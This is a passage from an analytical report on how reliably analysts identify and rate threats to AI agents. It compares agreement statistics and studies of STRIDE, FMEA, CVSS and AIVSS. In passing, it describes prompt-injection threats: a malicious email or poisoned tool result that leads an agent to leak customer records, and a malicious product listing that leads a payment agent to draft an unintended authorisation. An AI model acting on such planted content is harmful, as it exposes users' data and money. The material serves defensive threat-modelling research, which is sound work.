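All these calculations require somebody to decide which threats match. Suppose one analyst of the booking agent writes "a malicious email makes the agent leak customer records". Another writes two entries, "the agent emails records to an attacker" and "records leak through an image address in Telegram". If matching threats must have the same level of detail, nothing matches and the overlap is 0. If each threat can match only one other, there is one match and the overlap is 1/2. If a broad threat can match several narrow ones, everything matches and the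 overlap is 1.

In the larger example, a judge who accepted 12 matches instead of 10 would raise the overlap from 0.40 to 0.52 and lower the estimated total from 30 to 25. A stricter judge who accepted only 8 would lower the overlap to 0.30 and raise the estimated total to 37.5.

The best evidence on this problem comes from usability testing. In a study completed in 2007, Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novice evaluators test a product and then match the problems they had found, first individually and then in teams. Ten experts matched the same problems independently. Agreement between evaluators was about 40% and varied little with who did the matching, but the individuals, teams and experts fundamentally disagreed about which problems were the same. Similar agreement figures can therefore come from quite different sets of matches.

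Researchers often don't report their matching rule. Among the usability studies covered in MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, only one defined when two descriptions counted as the same problem.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) give explicit rules for deciding when two threats match. They had catalogued 48 threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets agents pay on a user's behalf, and wanted to know how many would also be found by STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to apply STRIDE. A full match had to cover the affected component, the failure, its effect on security and any relevant features of the deployment. A partial match could omit or generalise a detail specific to the protocol. Several generated threats could together match one in the catalogue.

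The researchers found 19 full matches and 13 partial ones, for a coverage of 32/48, or 67%. Full matches alone give 40%. A second language model proposed the matches, and the researchers checked these by hand. They did not look for matches the model had missed, so the true coverage could be higher. But they acknowledge that the catalogue and the tool used the same definitions of the payment process and its security properties, which may have increased the agreement.

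### Comparing ratings

Once researchers have matched the threats, they can compare the ratings. Exact agreement is the share of threats that both analysts rate the same. It can be high even if the analysts don't read the threat descriptions, because two analysts who rate nearly everything Medium will usually agree.

Three common coefficients correct for this. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, give the formulas for Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, which have the same general form:

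Coefficient = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The difference lies in how to calculate Pe:

- For kappa with two raters, multiply the share of ratings that one rater puts in a category by the share that the other puts there, then add the results for all categories.
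- For AC1, let π be the average share of ratings in a category. Add up π × (1 − π) for all categories and divide by the number of categories minus one.

Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

Alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, and De is the disagreement expected if everyone's ratings were pooled and paired at random. Alpha works with more than two raters and with missing ratings.

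An invented case shows how far the coefficients can differ. Two analysts rate 100 threats as Medium or High. Both rate 90 of them Medium. Of the other ten, each analyst rates a different five High and the rest Medium. Exact agreement is 90%, and each analyst rates 95% of the threats Medium.

For kappa, Pe = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

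The pooled ratings used to calculate alpha include 190 Medium and 10 High. The expected disagreement is De = 2 × 190 × 10 / (200 × 199), or about 0.0955. The observed disagreement is 0.10, so alpha = 1 − 0.10 / 0.0955, or about −0.05.

For AC1, Pe = 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so AC1 = (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89.

The coefficients converge if the ratings are balanced. Suppose the analysts had agreed on 45 Medium threats and 45 High ones, with the same ten disagreements:

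| Measure | 90 both Medium, none both High | 45 both Medium, 45 both High |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

This is the prevalence effect. As one category comes to dominate, the expected agreement for kappa rises towards 100%, so even very high observed agreement looks like chance. For AC1, the expected agreement falls towards zero, and Zec and colleagues note that it never exceeds 0.5. In their data, three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials as randomising either individuals or communities. Nearly all the trials randomised individuals. Observed agreement was 0.842, kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881.

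Zec and colleagues conclude that it might always be appropriate to use AC1, but another of their results suggests that AC1 can be high because evaluators share a lack of expertise. When the evaluators classified the design of each trial, AC1 was 0.781. Zec and colleagues think the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs, which helps explain why they chose the most common one so often. Similarly, two analysts who rated every threat Medium because neither could recognise a serious one would get a perfect AC1 of 1.

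In the invented case, each analyst rated five threats High, and the other analyst rated all five Medium. A team that planned to fix only the High threats would fix entirely different ones depending on which analyst it followed. Specific agreement measures how far the analysts agree on a single category. It is twice the number of threats that both analysts put in the category, divided by the total number of times they used it. For Medium it is 180/190, or about 0.95, and for High it is 0/10, or 0.

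Naik and colleagues use specific agreement to interpret their low alphas. On whether an agent was runnable, 74 of 80 ratings were identical but alpha was only 0.50. The low alpha hardly mattered, because no rating was below the pass mark. On whether an agent made its failures visible, alpha was 0.22 and specific agreement on a failing rating was only 0.25, so the judges did disagree about which agents should fail.

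Agreement measures for ordered scales, such as AC2 (a version of Gwet's coefficient) and the ordinal form of alpha, treat a disagreement between neighbouring ratings as less serious than one between distant ratings. MAESTRO's playbook has four risk bands, so the common quadratic weights give a one-band difference 1 − (1/3)², or 89%, of the credit for full agreement. This is reasonable for describing how close two analysts' ratings are, but under the playbook's rules, the difference between High and Critical determines whether the team should block a deployment.

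Finally, researchers can compare ratings only for threats that both analysts listed. The analysts with 20 and 15 threats could agree perfectly on the ten they share and still have 15 others that only one of them rated. Naik and colleagues had this problem when the evidence changed. Alpha was 0.812 for capabilities that both panels had rated, but 0.63 when "not assessed" was counted as a separate category.

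### What customary thresholds mean

Many researchers describe kappa with Landis and Koch's labels, in which 0.41–0.60 is "moderate", 0.61–0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Naik and colleagues use a conventional cut-off of 0.667 for alpha, and *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* treats 0.80 or more as excellent for both kappa and AC1. These thresholds give researchers a common vocabulary, but they do not indicate how many ratings are correct or how much disagreement a particular decision can tolerate.

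The label can also depend on which coefficient is used. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one set of psychiatric diagnoses had a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, which would be "substantial" on the same scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying the kappa labels to AC1. Aviv and colleagues used 0.61 as a reference point in an eight-rater study of agent payment threats, but acknowledge that it is not a validated cut-off for AC2.

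Small samples make the labels even less certain. Lewis and Sauro give a hypothetical example in which two raters make 50 yes-or-no judgements. Kappa is 0.58, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.31 to 0.86, or from "fair" to "almost perfect". Many threat models contain fewer than 50 threats, which would usually make the interval wider.

Better-than-chance agreement is also a low standard. The original report on the forensic examiners concluded that their determinations were generally reproducible because observed agreement exceeded expected agreement. The 2022 re-analysis examined what the report meant by "expected agreement" and reached the opposite conclusion.

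### From agreement to soundness

A team that reports high agreement between analysts may want its readers to infer that the threat model is sound. The inference requires five premises, each of which can fail:

1. The analysts agree about whatever affects the decision. They may agree only about the threats they both listed, or about the many Medium threats and not the few High ones.
2. They reached their results separately. *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement* describes a common rule for pairs of judges: if their ratings differ by more than one category, a third judge's rating replaces the more discrepant one, and judges who are discrepant too often face retraining or dismissal. This puts pressure on them to conform to "an imaginary consensus".
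3. They do not share a source of error. Two analysts can work in separate rooms and still rely on the same incomplete catalogue or mistaken diagram, and language models can have blind spots in common.
4. Their lists contain the important threats. Agreement about the listed threats is no evidence about a threat that neither analyst considered.
5. The documents they studied describe the system as it runs. If the developer turns the sandbox off after the analysts have read the settings, they can agree perfectly about a system that no longer exists.

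Agreement between analysts is evidence that they are right when their errors are independent. Suppose two analysts must decide whether each threat is High, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will both be right on 64% of threats and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%, and 94% of their shared answers will be correct. If they always make the same errors, they will agree on every threat, but only 80% of their shared answers will be correct, so their agreement provides less assurance.

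Language models showed a similar gap between agreement and demonstrated validity when they rated emotional-support conversations. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an ordinal alpha of 0.91 among the models, but a correlation of only about 0.40 between their scores and human ratings. The models could still be right, because people also agree poorly about such conversations, but the high alpha can't establish that.

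When Naik and colleagues assess their own scheme, they ask separately whether the ratings reflect the files, whether other judges would reach the same result, whether a low level reflects weak engineering and not just missing evidence, and whether the level is a good basis for decisions. Their agreement figures bear on the second question. Naik and colleagues offer no evidence yet that the levels are a good basis for decisions.

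### Threat models as a means of shared understanding

Some people value threat modelling mainly for what a team learns by doing it. On this view, agreement between separate analysts is the wrong test. Hornbæk and Frøkjær similarly propose treating the matching of usability problems as a way to make sense of them, without assuming that a correct set of matches exists. NIST also recognises this use of a threat model when it says that a threat scenario "tells a story" and so helps people communicate about risk.

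This view is most convincing for a design discussion. If a colleague corrects the developer's mistaken belief about what the sandbox protects, the discussion has succeeded, even if another pair would have discussed the plugin instead. Differences between analysts are useful here because they give the team more to consider. NIST similarly notes that an analyst who starts with attackers may miss risks that one who starts with assets would find, so using both starting points can improve the analysis. But a team can also come to share a mistaken understanding, so its satisfaction with the discussion is not evidence that the threat model is valid.

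Comparing systems requires reproducibility, or at least one analyst with good repeatability. Suppose the developer is choosing between OpenClaw and another assistant, and different analysts give them risk scores of 6 and 4. The difference could come entirely from the analysts, since people following MATRA could justify 4, 6 or 9 for the mistaken cancellation alone. If one analyst rates both assistants, any consistent harshness will affect both scores and distort the comparison less. The same applies to comparing this year's threat model with last year's, except that the system may also have changed, so a different result may be correct.

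An audit needs both reproducibility and validity. An auditor has to decide whether to rely on somebody else's threat model, and usually wasn't present for the discussions behind it, so the original team's shared understanding is of little help. NIST says qualitative assessments are more repeatable and reproducible when analysts record the reasons for each rating and use defined tables to combine ratings. With such a record, the auditor can check whether another competent person would reach the same rating. To check whether the rating is right, the auditor also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the analysts' opinions, such as a test of whether the agent can still email a customer record to an outsider when its sandbox is on.

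## Whether different analysts find the same threats

The most direct evidence on agents is a comparison of two threat lists for one payment system, one written by people and the other generated by a language model. This comparison cannot show how much two human analysts would differ. The studies that can show this cover conventional software and hospital prescribing, and all date from 2022 or earlier.

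### Two lists for an agent payment system

In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues published a catalogue of 48 threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user authorises a purchase through a cryptographically signed record. The merchant and the payment companies check this record before any money moves. The researchers used MAESTRO to look for threats in five kinds of deployment. The simplest has one shopping agent dealing with one merchant's agent, and another has a marketplace in front of many sellers. Many of the threats arise before anyone signs anything. For example, a malicious product listing can lead the agent to draw up an authorisation that the user never intended, and its signature will still be valid.

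The researchers then ran the STRIDE-GPT tool once for each kind of deployment. They gave it the protocol's roles, stages and security properties, but no MAESTRO terms, threat titles, examples or expected number of threats. The tool produced 124 rows, each describing one threat scenario, with 28 for the marketplace and 24 for each of the other deployments.

A second language model matched 32 of the 48 catalogued threats, fully or partly, to the tool's 124 rows. The researchers checked the results by hand and changed only one, from a full match to a partial one. Every row matched something in the catalogue, so the tool apparently found no threats that the researchers lacked. The two lists together therefore contain 48 threats, and their overlap equals the coverage, 32/48 or 0.67.

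The tool did best on threats in which somebody acts under another party's authority, matching eight of nine. It did worst on accountability threats, such as missing evidence in a later dispute, matching three of seven. STRIDE has a category for repudiation, so a missing category does not explain the low figure. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance.

Two outside annotators, each with five years of cybersecurity experience, judged whether each of the 16 unmatched threats was valid and whether it repeated one of the 32 matched threats. One annotator accepted all 16. The other accepted 15 and thought the last was a repeat, but the two then agreed to count it as distinct. This is good evidence that the 16 belong in the catalogue, but not that STRIDE-GPT missed them, because the annotators worked from the catalogue and the protocol's documentation, without the tool's 124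 rows. The judging model may have overlooked matches for some of the 16, and a second run of the tool might have produced others.

The finding that the tool added nothing is weaker than it looks. A partial match could ignore a detail specific to the protocol, so a row with a new detail could be counted as an existing, broader threat. One row could also support several catalogue entries. The catalogue and the tool shared their inputs, so they were likely to share gaps.

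Capture-recapture cannot show how many threats are missing from both lists here, because the longer list contains every threat on the shorter one. In that case the formula always gives the length of the longer list as the total (48 × 32 / 32 = 48), which implies that no threats remain to be found, however incomplete both lists are.

### Precision and recall of human analysts

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured how well 41 master's students in ten teams applied STRIDE to a newspaper publishing system. Every team had the same 50 pages of documentation, the same catalogue of threats and the same starting assumptions that the system had no login or access controls, no logging and no encryption. The teams began in a four-hour lab session and had about ten days to finish. Two security experts marked the 260 threats the teams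 reported and initially disagreed about fewer than 4%.

The experts accepted 211 of the 260 threats. Precision averaged 0.81, but recall averaged only 0.36 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.96. One exceptional team raised the average recall, and the median was about 0.26.

To measure recall, the experts counted a threat in the catalogue as missed if it applied to the system and the team gave no example of it. The teams already had the catalogue, so they could have scored well by working through it, but most teams left out most of its threats. This casts some doubt on any framework that relies on a catalogue to make analysts consistent.

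Each team chose which part of the publishing system to analyse, but that choice doesn't explain the spread in recall. The three teams that chose the part used by readers and advertisers had recalls of 0.25, 0.63 and 0.96. Scandariato and colleagues do not report how many threats any two teams shared, but these three teams found 15, 38 and 53 correct threats, so the overlap between the shortest and longest lists of correct threats was at most 15/53, or 0.28.

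*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* reported much lower precision than the original experiment. In the replication, 45 master's students analysed a home monitoring system in 22 teams, nearly all of them pairs. Precision averaged 0.40 for the element variant and 0.43 for the interaction variant, compared with 0.62 and 0.58 in the original, which had 110 students in larger teams with about twice as much time. Precision varied much more between teams than between variants. The two variants' averages differed by only 0.03 in the replication and 0.04 in the original, while individual teams in the replication ranged from 0 to 0.87.

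Some of the gap between the precision figures of 0.81 and 0.40 comes from how entries were marked. In the replication, an entry without a clear description counted as wrong, even if it named the right element and STRIDE category. At least one team using each variant listed many categories with no description or assumption. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the marking rules.

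### Separate teams on the same system

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) studied two teams of people who do threat analysis in the car industry, one with three members and one with four. They analysed software that lets a driver or technician update a vehicle's control units from a phone. Both teams had the same documents and six hours over two days. The smaller team used ordinary STRIDE, in which analysts list threats first and set priorities afterwards. The larger team used eSTRIDE, in which analysts first decide which assets matter most and then look only for threats to those.

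The STRIDE team documented 27 threats, but the researchers could confirm only 12 because the other 15 were too vague to judge. The eSTRIDE team documented 13, all of them correct, so the two teams had nearly the same number of confirmed threats. Tuma and colleagues left the vague entries out of their calculation, which gives both teams a precision of 1. Under the replication's stricter approach, the STRIDE team would have scored 12/27, or 0.44.

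The two teams found 19 different correct threats between them, and six appeared on both lists, an overlap of 0.32. They agreed more about serious threats. The STRIDE team found four high-priority threats, all among the eight that the eSTRIDE team found, so the overlap was 0.50. For medium and low priorities combined, the overlap was 2/11, or 0.18. This is mildly reassuring, although the STRIDE team still missed half of the known high-priority threats. The study cannot show how much of the difference came from the techniques and how much from the people, because each technique had only one team and one of the teams had an extra member, a trainee.

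Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, gave two teams the same method. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team maps a process, lists the ways each step could fail, and scores each failure. This resembles threat modelling, except that most of the failures are accidents. Each team had seven members, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists from the same hospital trust. Both analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, in adult patients. To control the comparison, Shebl had both teams meet four times for 90 minutes, use the same start and end points for the process, and exclude the same groups of patients.

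Each team listed 50 failures, and 17 were common to both, which is about 20% of the roughly 83 different failures. Shebl reports 17%, dividing by the combined total of 100, which counts the common failures twice. The teams also shared few causes (10 of 43 different ones) and few recommendations (9 of 56).

| Study and system | First list | Second list | On both | Overlap | Added by the second list |
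|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviv and colleagues: agent payments | 48 | 32 | 32 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Tuma and colleagues: vehicle updates | 13 | 12 | 6 | 0.32 | 6 |
| Shebl: antibiotics | 50 | 50 | 17 | 0.20 | 33 |

The second list for agent payments consists of the catalogue threats that the tool's 124 rows matched. The higher overlap in that study does not mean that threat modelling is more consistent for agents, because the inputs were shared and some matches were partial.

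### Why the lists differ

Some differences arise when the analysts draw the system, before they look for threats. Shebl fixed the beginning and end of the antibiotic process, but the teams divided the middle differently. The team with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step, and the team with four pharmacists included two pharmacy reviews. In the vehicle study, the STRIDE team removed an outside party and three data stores from its diagram on the second day, which also removed any threats specific to those parts. Of the six threats that only the STRIDE team found, the eSTRIDE team had skipped three because its technique excluded them from the search.

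Tuma and Mbaka (2022), in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, planned an experiment that would give every participant the same diagram, to make their threat lists easier to compare. This is a sensible way to isolate the decisions analysts make once they have a diagram, but it would also make them look more consistent than they are in practice, when they usually have to draw the diagram themselves.

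Assumptions can also remove threats. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 written assumptions in 96 threat models of a single system and found that analysts used them mainly to exclude threats. In the publishing study, one team assumed that storage was unlimited, which ruled out some denial-of-service threats. Another assumed that the publisher shared its storage with other systems, which added disclosure threats. Both teams recorded their assumptions, so a reader could see why their lists differed.

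Tuma and Mbaka point out that assumptions are often implicit, and the STRIDE team in the vehicle study agreed on several without writing them down. If an analyst of the booking agent silently assumes that the email plugin's author is honest, a reader will find no plugin threats and won't know whether the analyst dismissed them or never thought of them. Aviv and colleagues avoid this problem by listing their baseline assumptions. One is that no language model controls the screen on which the user approves a payment. A team whose product breaks that assumption knows to look for more threats.

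Lists also differ in detail. In the antibiotic study, one team listed failure to find a doctor to write the prescription. Shebl matched this to three entries on the other list, which distinguished prescriptions written from experience, from a treatment protocol and from laboratory results. The two teams had much the same problem in mind, but vague wording can also hide missing analysis. For one threat to the phone app, the eSTRIDE team specified which data an attacker could collect and what the attacker could then reach. The STRIDE team wrote, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The recordings show that its members agreed somebody could hack the phone but did not discuss how.

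Analysts who find the same threat may still classify it differently. The vehicle teams argued about where spoofing ends and tampering or repudiation begins. Aviv and colleagues' catalogue has five families of threat, each defined by what the attack corrupts, such as the agent's context, the authority to sign, or the state of the transaction. When a threat fits several families, their rule is to assign it to the one where the protocol's guarantees first fail.

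They illustrate the rule with two agents that share a tool server. A poisoned tool result puts hostile text into one agent's context and leaks transaction data from the other. They put this threat in the corrupted-context family, because the hostile text is what first diverts the purchase from the user's intention, and treat the leak as a consequence. But they describe the two effects as simultaneous, so "first" has to mean first in the explanation, not first in time. An analyst at a company mainly worried about privacy could reasonably start with the leak.

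The rule also separates two threats that would look almost identical to a user. One is a corruption of content, where the approval screen shows a summary that doesn't match the details the user is signing. The other is a corruption of authority, where an attacker takes over the approval step so that the user approves a decoy while the real authorisation is signed underneath. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ, but an analyst who hasn't read the rule could easily put both threats in the same family or merge them into one.

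*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 66 studies, lets a threat carry several labels. Analysts therefore do not have to choose one family, though they can still disagree about which labels apply. Whether a threat can have one label or several affects measured reliability. Allowing only one family per threat gives tidy totals, but if researchers accept a match only when the category is right, as they did in the STRIDE replication, they will count a disagreement about categories as a failure to find the threat.

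Stopping early probably matters less than the vehicle study suggests. The STRIDE team in that study finished about an hour before the other team and missed four high-priority threats. But in the publishing study, the number of correct threats a team found had no clear relationship to the time it spent.

The remaining cause, real gaps in knowledge, is the hardest to demonstrate. When the STRIDE team missed a threat that the other team had found, its notes sometimes show that it had considered the right category and found no problem. In one case it wrote, "Repudiation is not a problem." Even with recordings of the sessions, Tuma and colleagues could not tell whether the team did not know how an attack could work or had not discussed the question for long enough.

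### Whether separate lists complement each other

Shebl concluded from the antibiotic study that failure mode analysis is not a reliable way to identify failures. A defender of the method could reply that the two teams noticed different failures, so a hospital is better off with both lists than with one. On this view, an overlap of 0.20 is an advantage, because the second team added 33 failures to the first team's 50.

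The reply works only for some kinds of difference. If two analysts describe the same threat in different words or put it in different categories, merging their lists adds a duplicate but no new information. Merging also accumulates mistakes. In the replication, the average team that applied STRIDE to each element listed about 5 correct threats and 11 wrong ones, so combining two such lists would produce more than 20 wrong entries, unless the teams had made the same mistakes.

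One team can also benefit more than the other, and neither can know in advance which it will be. In the vehicle study, the STRIDE team would have doubled its number of high-priority threats, from four to eight, by reading the eSTRIDE team's list. The eSTRIDE team would have gained six threats from the STRIDE team's list, none of them high-priority.

The most serious problem is that both teams can miss the same failure. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the antibiotic lists with three years of reports from the hospitals' own incident database. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a kind that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most frequently reported failure, which neither team had included among the about 83 different failures they listed between them. Staff don't report every incident, so the database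 is incomplete too, but it still revealed this omission.

Capture-recapture would have given some warning that both teams had missed failures. Each team listed 50 failures, and 17 appeared on both lists, so the method estimates a total of 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147. The two lists together contain 83, which leaves about 64 missing from both. That estimate may be too high because the teams had different mixes of professions, and the method can't identify the missing failures or show whether any of them is common.

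The reply supports the critic's main point about single lists. If a second team can add 33 failures, the first team's list lacked at least 33, and its contents depended heavily on who compiled it. Complementary lists are a good reason to use several analysts, but they don't make it any safer to rely on one.

Combining the work of several teams might give more reliable results. If each team finds 36% of the applicable threats, the average in the publishing study, and teams succeed or fail independently, the lists from two teams would have an expected overlap of about 0.22. A list combining the work of two teams would cover about 59% of the threats, and two such lists would overlap by about 0.42. Five teams together would cover about 89%. These figures are optimistic, because some threats are harder to find than others and, as the omitted doses show, teams miss some of the same ones. None of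 the studies tested the idea directly by comparing combined lists from different sets of teams.

Whether low overlap counts against the method therefore depends on which differences remain after the analysts agree on the boundaries, write down their assumptions and match entries that mean the same thing. Differences that disappear at that stage are documentation faults, and a better template could remove many of them. Any that remain show that one analyst considered something the other did not, and their importance depends on whether the threat is real and serious.

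### What carries over to agents

The causes of disagreement should carry over to agents, because analysts have to make the same decisions. For example, they decide whether the booking agent's browser is part of its gateway, whether to trust the plugin's author, and whether a leak by email and a leak through a Telegram image are one threat or two. The finding that people leave out much of a catalogue even when it is in front of them is also relevant, because every framework for agents draws on catalogues.

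The antibiotic study may be more relevant to AI agents than its subject suggests. The students and engineers in the three STRIDE studies looked mainly for attacks, while the hospital teams looked for mistakes by competent people doing routine work. Such mistakes are much more like the booking agent cancelling the wrong customers' reservations. The omitted doses suggest that analysts may overlook this kind of failure because it is so ordinary.

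These precision and recall figures can't be applied directly to AI agents, because they depended on the students, the documentation, the catalogue and the marking rules. Results for agents could be higher or lower. Threats to agents are newer and less familiar, which would tend to lower recall, but the frameworks share sources, which would tend to raise overlap in the threats analysts find.

Researchers would also find it harder to say which threats are real. Baek and colleagues distinguish between threats that people have described and threats that someone has tested on a working agent. In the 22 experimental studies they examined closely, most attacks worked through prompts, memory or tools, and most targets were single agents. Researchers compiling a reference list for the booking agent could therefore draw on experiments for the malicious support email. For several agents that negotiate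 and pay one another, they would have to rely more on expert opinion, so a low recall score might reflect a weakness in the list rather than in the analyst.

None of these studies had several people independently model the same agent. The payments comparison comes closest, but it compared human researchers using MAESTRO with a language model using STRIDE, so both the analyst and the framework differed. The 16 unmatched threats could be due to the framework, the model, the single run or the judge. To find out how much human analysts differ, researchers would need to give several of them the same agent, documents and framework, and compare what they wrote.

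## Whether different analysts rate threats alike

Researchers have tested the reliability of threat ratings for AI agents more directly than the reliability of threat lists. Aviv and colleagues had eight people separately rate a sample of their 48 payment threats, and the ratings were very similar. People who score flaws in conventional software agree with each other much less, and sometimes disagree with their own earlier scores. The difference probably comes more from what the eight raters had to judge than from agents being easier to assess.

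### How AIVSS scores a threat

The raters used OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which builds on the older Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for software flaws. In CVSS version 4.0, an analyst chooses a value for each of 11 base metrics, such as whether an attacker can reach the system over a network and how badly an attack would damage the integrity of its data. A published procedure turns these choices into a score from 0 to 10.

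AIVSS adds ten factors that describe the agent: autonomy, tool use, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, unpredictability, self-modification, planning, awareness of context, and opacity. Each factor scores 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is partly present and 1 if it is fully present. OWASP chose only three levels to make the ratings more repeatable. Aviv and colleagues used version 0.5, which averages the two parts:

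AIVSS = (CVSS score + sum of the ten factors) / 2 × threat multiplier × mitigation factor

They set the threat multiplier to 0.97, the value for a demonstrated attack that is not yet widely used. They assumed no defences, so they set the mitigation factor to 1. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, those from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and those above 8.9 are Critical.

For example, the malicious product listing has a CVSS score of 8.3 and factors that add up to 6.5, so its AIVSS score is (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97, or 7.2, which is High. Lowering one factor by half a point would reduce the score to 6.9, which is Medium.

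### Eight raters and 25 threats

One person had originally scored all 48 threats. To test whether others would reach the same severity bands, Aviv and colleagues recruited four people from universities and four from industry. The sample of 25 threats had five from each family, covered the different bands and deliberately included some near the boundary of High.

Each rater practised on two examples, which did not count towards the results. All eight then rated the same five threats. The researchers split the other 20 into two batches of ten and gave each batch to four raters, two from each background. Each person therefore rated 15 threats, for a total of 120 ratings. The raters chose values for the 11 CVSS metrics and the ten agent factors. The researchers then calculated the scores and assigned the bands, so raters' arithmetic mistakes could not cause disagreement.

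| Agreement on severity bands | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.984 | 0.963 to 1.000 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.802 | 0.520 to 0.978 |
| Exact agreement between pairs of raters | 0.923 | 0.846 to 0.980 |

The bands also matched the original rater's in 111 of the 120 ratings (92.5%), a strong result for a sample that included borderline threats.

The researchers correctly predicted that the lower end of the AC2 interval would be at least 0.61. The alpha interval would have failed the same test. Alpha is more sensitive to the prevalence effect, and 25 threats are too few to estimate alpha precisely.

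The paper does not report agreement by band, so a reader cannot tell how often the raters agreed about High threats, which a team would normally fix first. Four of the five threats that everybody rated were High in the original scores, so at least 32 of the 120 ratings concerned High threats. The raters could have missed the original band on anywhere from none to nine of those 32 ratings, or up to 28% of them.

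### What the raters did not have to decide

The raters received a finished list of threats and a fixed deployment for each one. They did not have to draw the system, choose the attackers or decide whether two descriptions referred to the same threat. The scoring rules also settled some questions in advance, such as that an unauthorised payment counts as damage to integrity, and that the factor for unpredictability applies only if a decision by the language model helps the attack succeed. The study is therefore good evidence that people can apply a detailed rubric consistently, but it doesn't cover the judgements that come before scoring.

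The raters also did not have to judge existing defences, because the mitigation factor was fixed at 1. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) gives some idea of how hard that judgement is. Two assessors used the same frozen files to score the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60% of the controls and to within one level on 96.7%. Weighted kappa was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how much credit a near miss received.

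Most of the disagreements arose where documentation described a control but no file proved that the system enforced it. An analyst of the booking agent would face the same problem with the sandbox, which is off by default.

As with MATRA's scores, raters can agree on a threat's band but disagree on the ratings behind it. For example, if two raters both give a threat a CVSS score of 7.0, but one scores the agent factors at 1.5 in total and the other at 7.0, the threat will be Medium for both. They could then recommend different remedies. The paper gives no figures for agreement on individual metrics or factors.

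All nine people used the same rubric, so matching the original rater doesn't show that a rating is right. Aviv and colleagues did show independently that all eight High threats are feasible, by carrying out attacks that covered them on a test system. But they did not use these attacks to compare High threats with Medium ones, or measure what the attacks would cost a payment company, so the order of severity still depends on the scoring system.

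### How consistently people use CVSS

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who score vulnerabilities for work. Each person scored four of eight vulnerabilities using CVSS version 3.1. The researchers chose common types of vulnerability and focused on three metrics that experienced users had described as troublesome.

Participants agreed least on Scope, which records whether an attack affects anything beyond the flawed component. For each of the five vulnerabilities on which the researchers examined it, about 60% of people answered no and 40% yes. One participant wrote that "if you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses". For a serious browser flaw that requires the user to open a malicious page, changing only Scope can raise the score from 8.8 (High) to 9.6 (Critical).

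Other disagreements were about the meaning of words, so participants could understand an attack perfectly and still score it differently. In one case, an attacker stores malicious code on a web page, and the code runs when somebody visits. In the official examples, this attack requires "user interaction" because the victim has to visit the page, but only 58% of participants chose that answer.

Wunder and colleagues' results also show how a coefficient can be high when people choose different answers that are close together on the scale. For a flaw in Google Chrome, 70% of people said the attack came over a network and 30% said it was local. Finn's coefficient, which like AC2 accounts for distance on the scale, was a poor 0.33. For an attack that intercepts traffic, about 60% chose a network attack and nearly 30% an attack from an adjacent network, but the coefficient was 0.75, mainly because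 those two answers are next to each other on the scale.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the same vulnerabilities, mixed with two new ones. Of these participants, 68% changed the severity band of at least one of the repeated vulnerabilities. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 67 (57%) stayed in the same band, 27 moved higher and 24 moved lower, so the participants had not simply become stricter.

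The eight payment raters therefore agreed with one another more often than these CVSS users agreed with themselves. An earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, which Wunder and colleagues summarise, also found more disagreement. In that survey, 38% of ratings differed in severity from those in the US National Vulnerability Database, compared with 7.5% that differed from the original rater's band in the payments study.

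Some organisations score threats more consistently. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compared CVSS scores for vulnerabilities with identical descriptions and found little disagreement among those published by Oracle. A company may have its own conventions for a recurring type of flaw, or may reuse an earlier score. Either would make its scores consistent, but they could still be wrong.

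### Why the results differ

Part of the gap comes from the choice of cases. Wunder and colleagues looked for metrics and flaws that were likely to cause disagreement, and two of the four vulnerabilities in the follow-up were cases of a missing precaution, which some participants did not consider a vulnerability. Aviv and colleagues sampled across their catalogue. Agreement would probably have been lower if they had selected only the threats their own team argued about.

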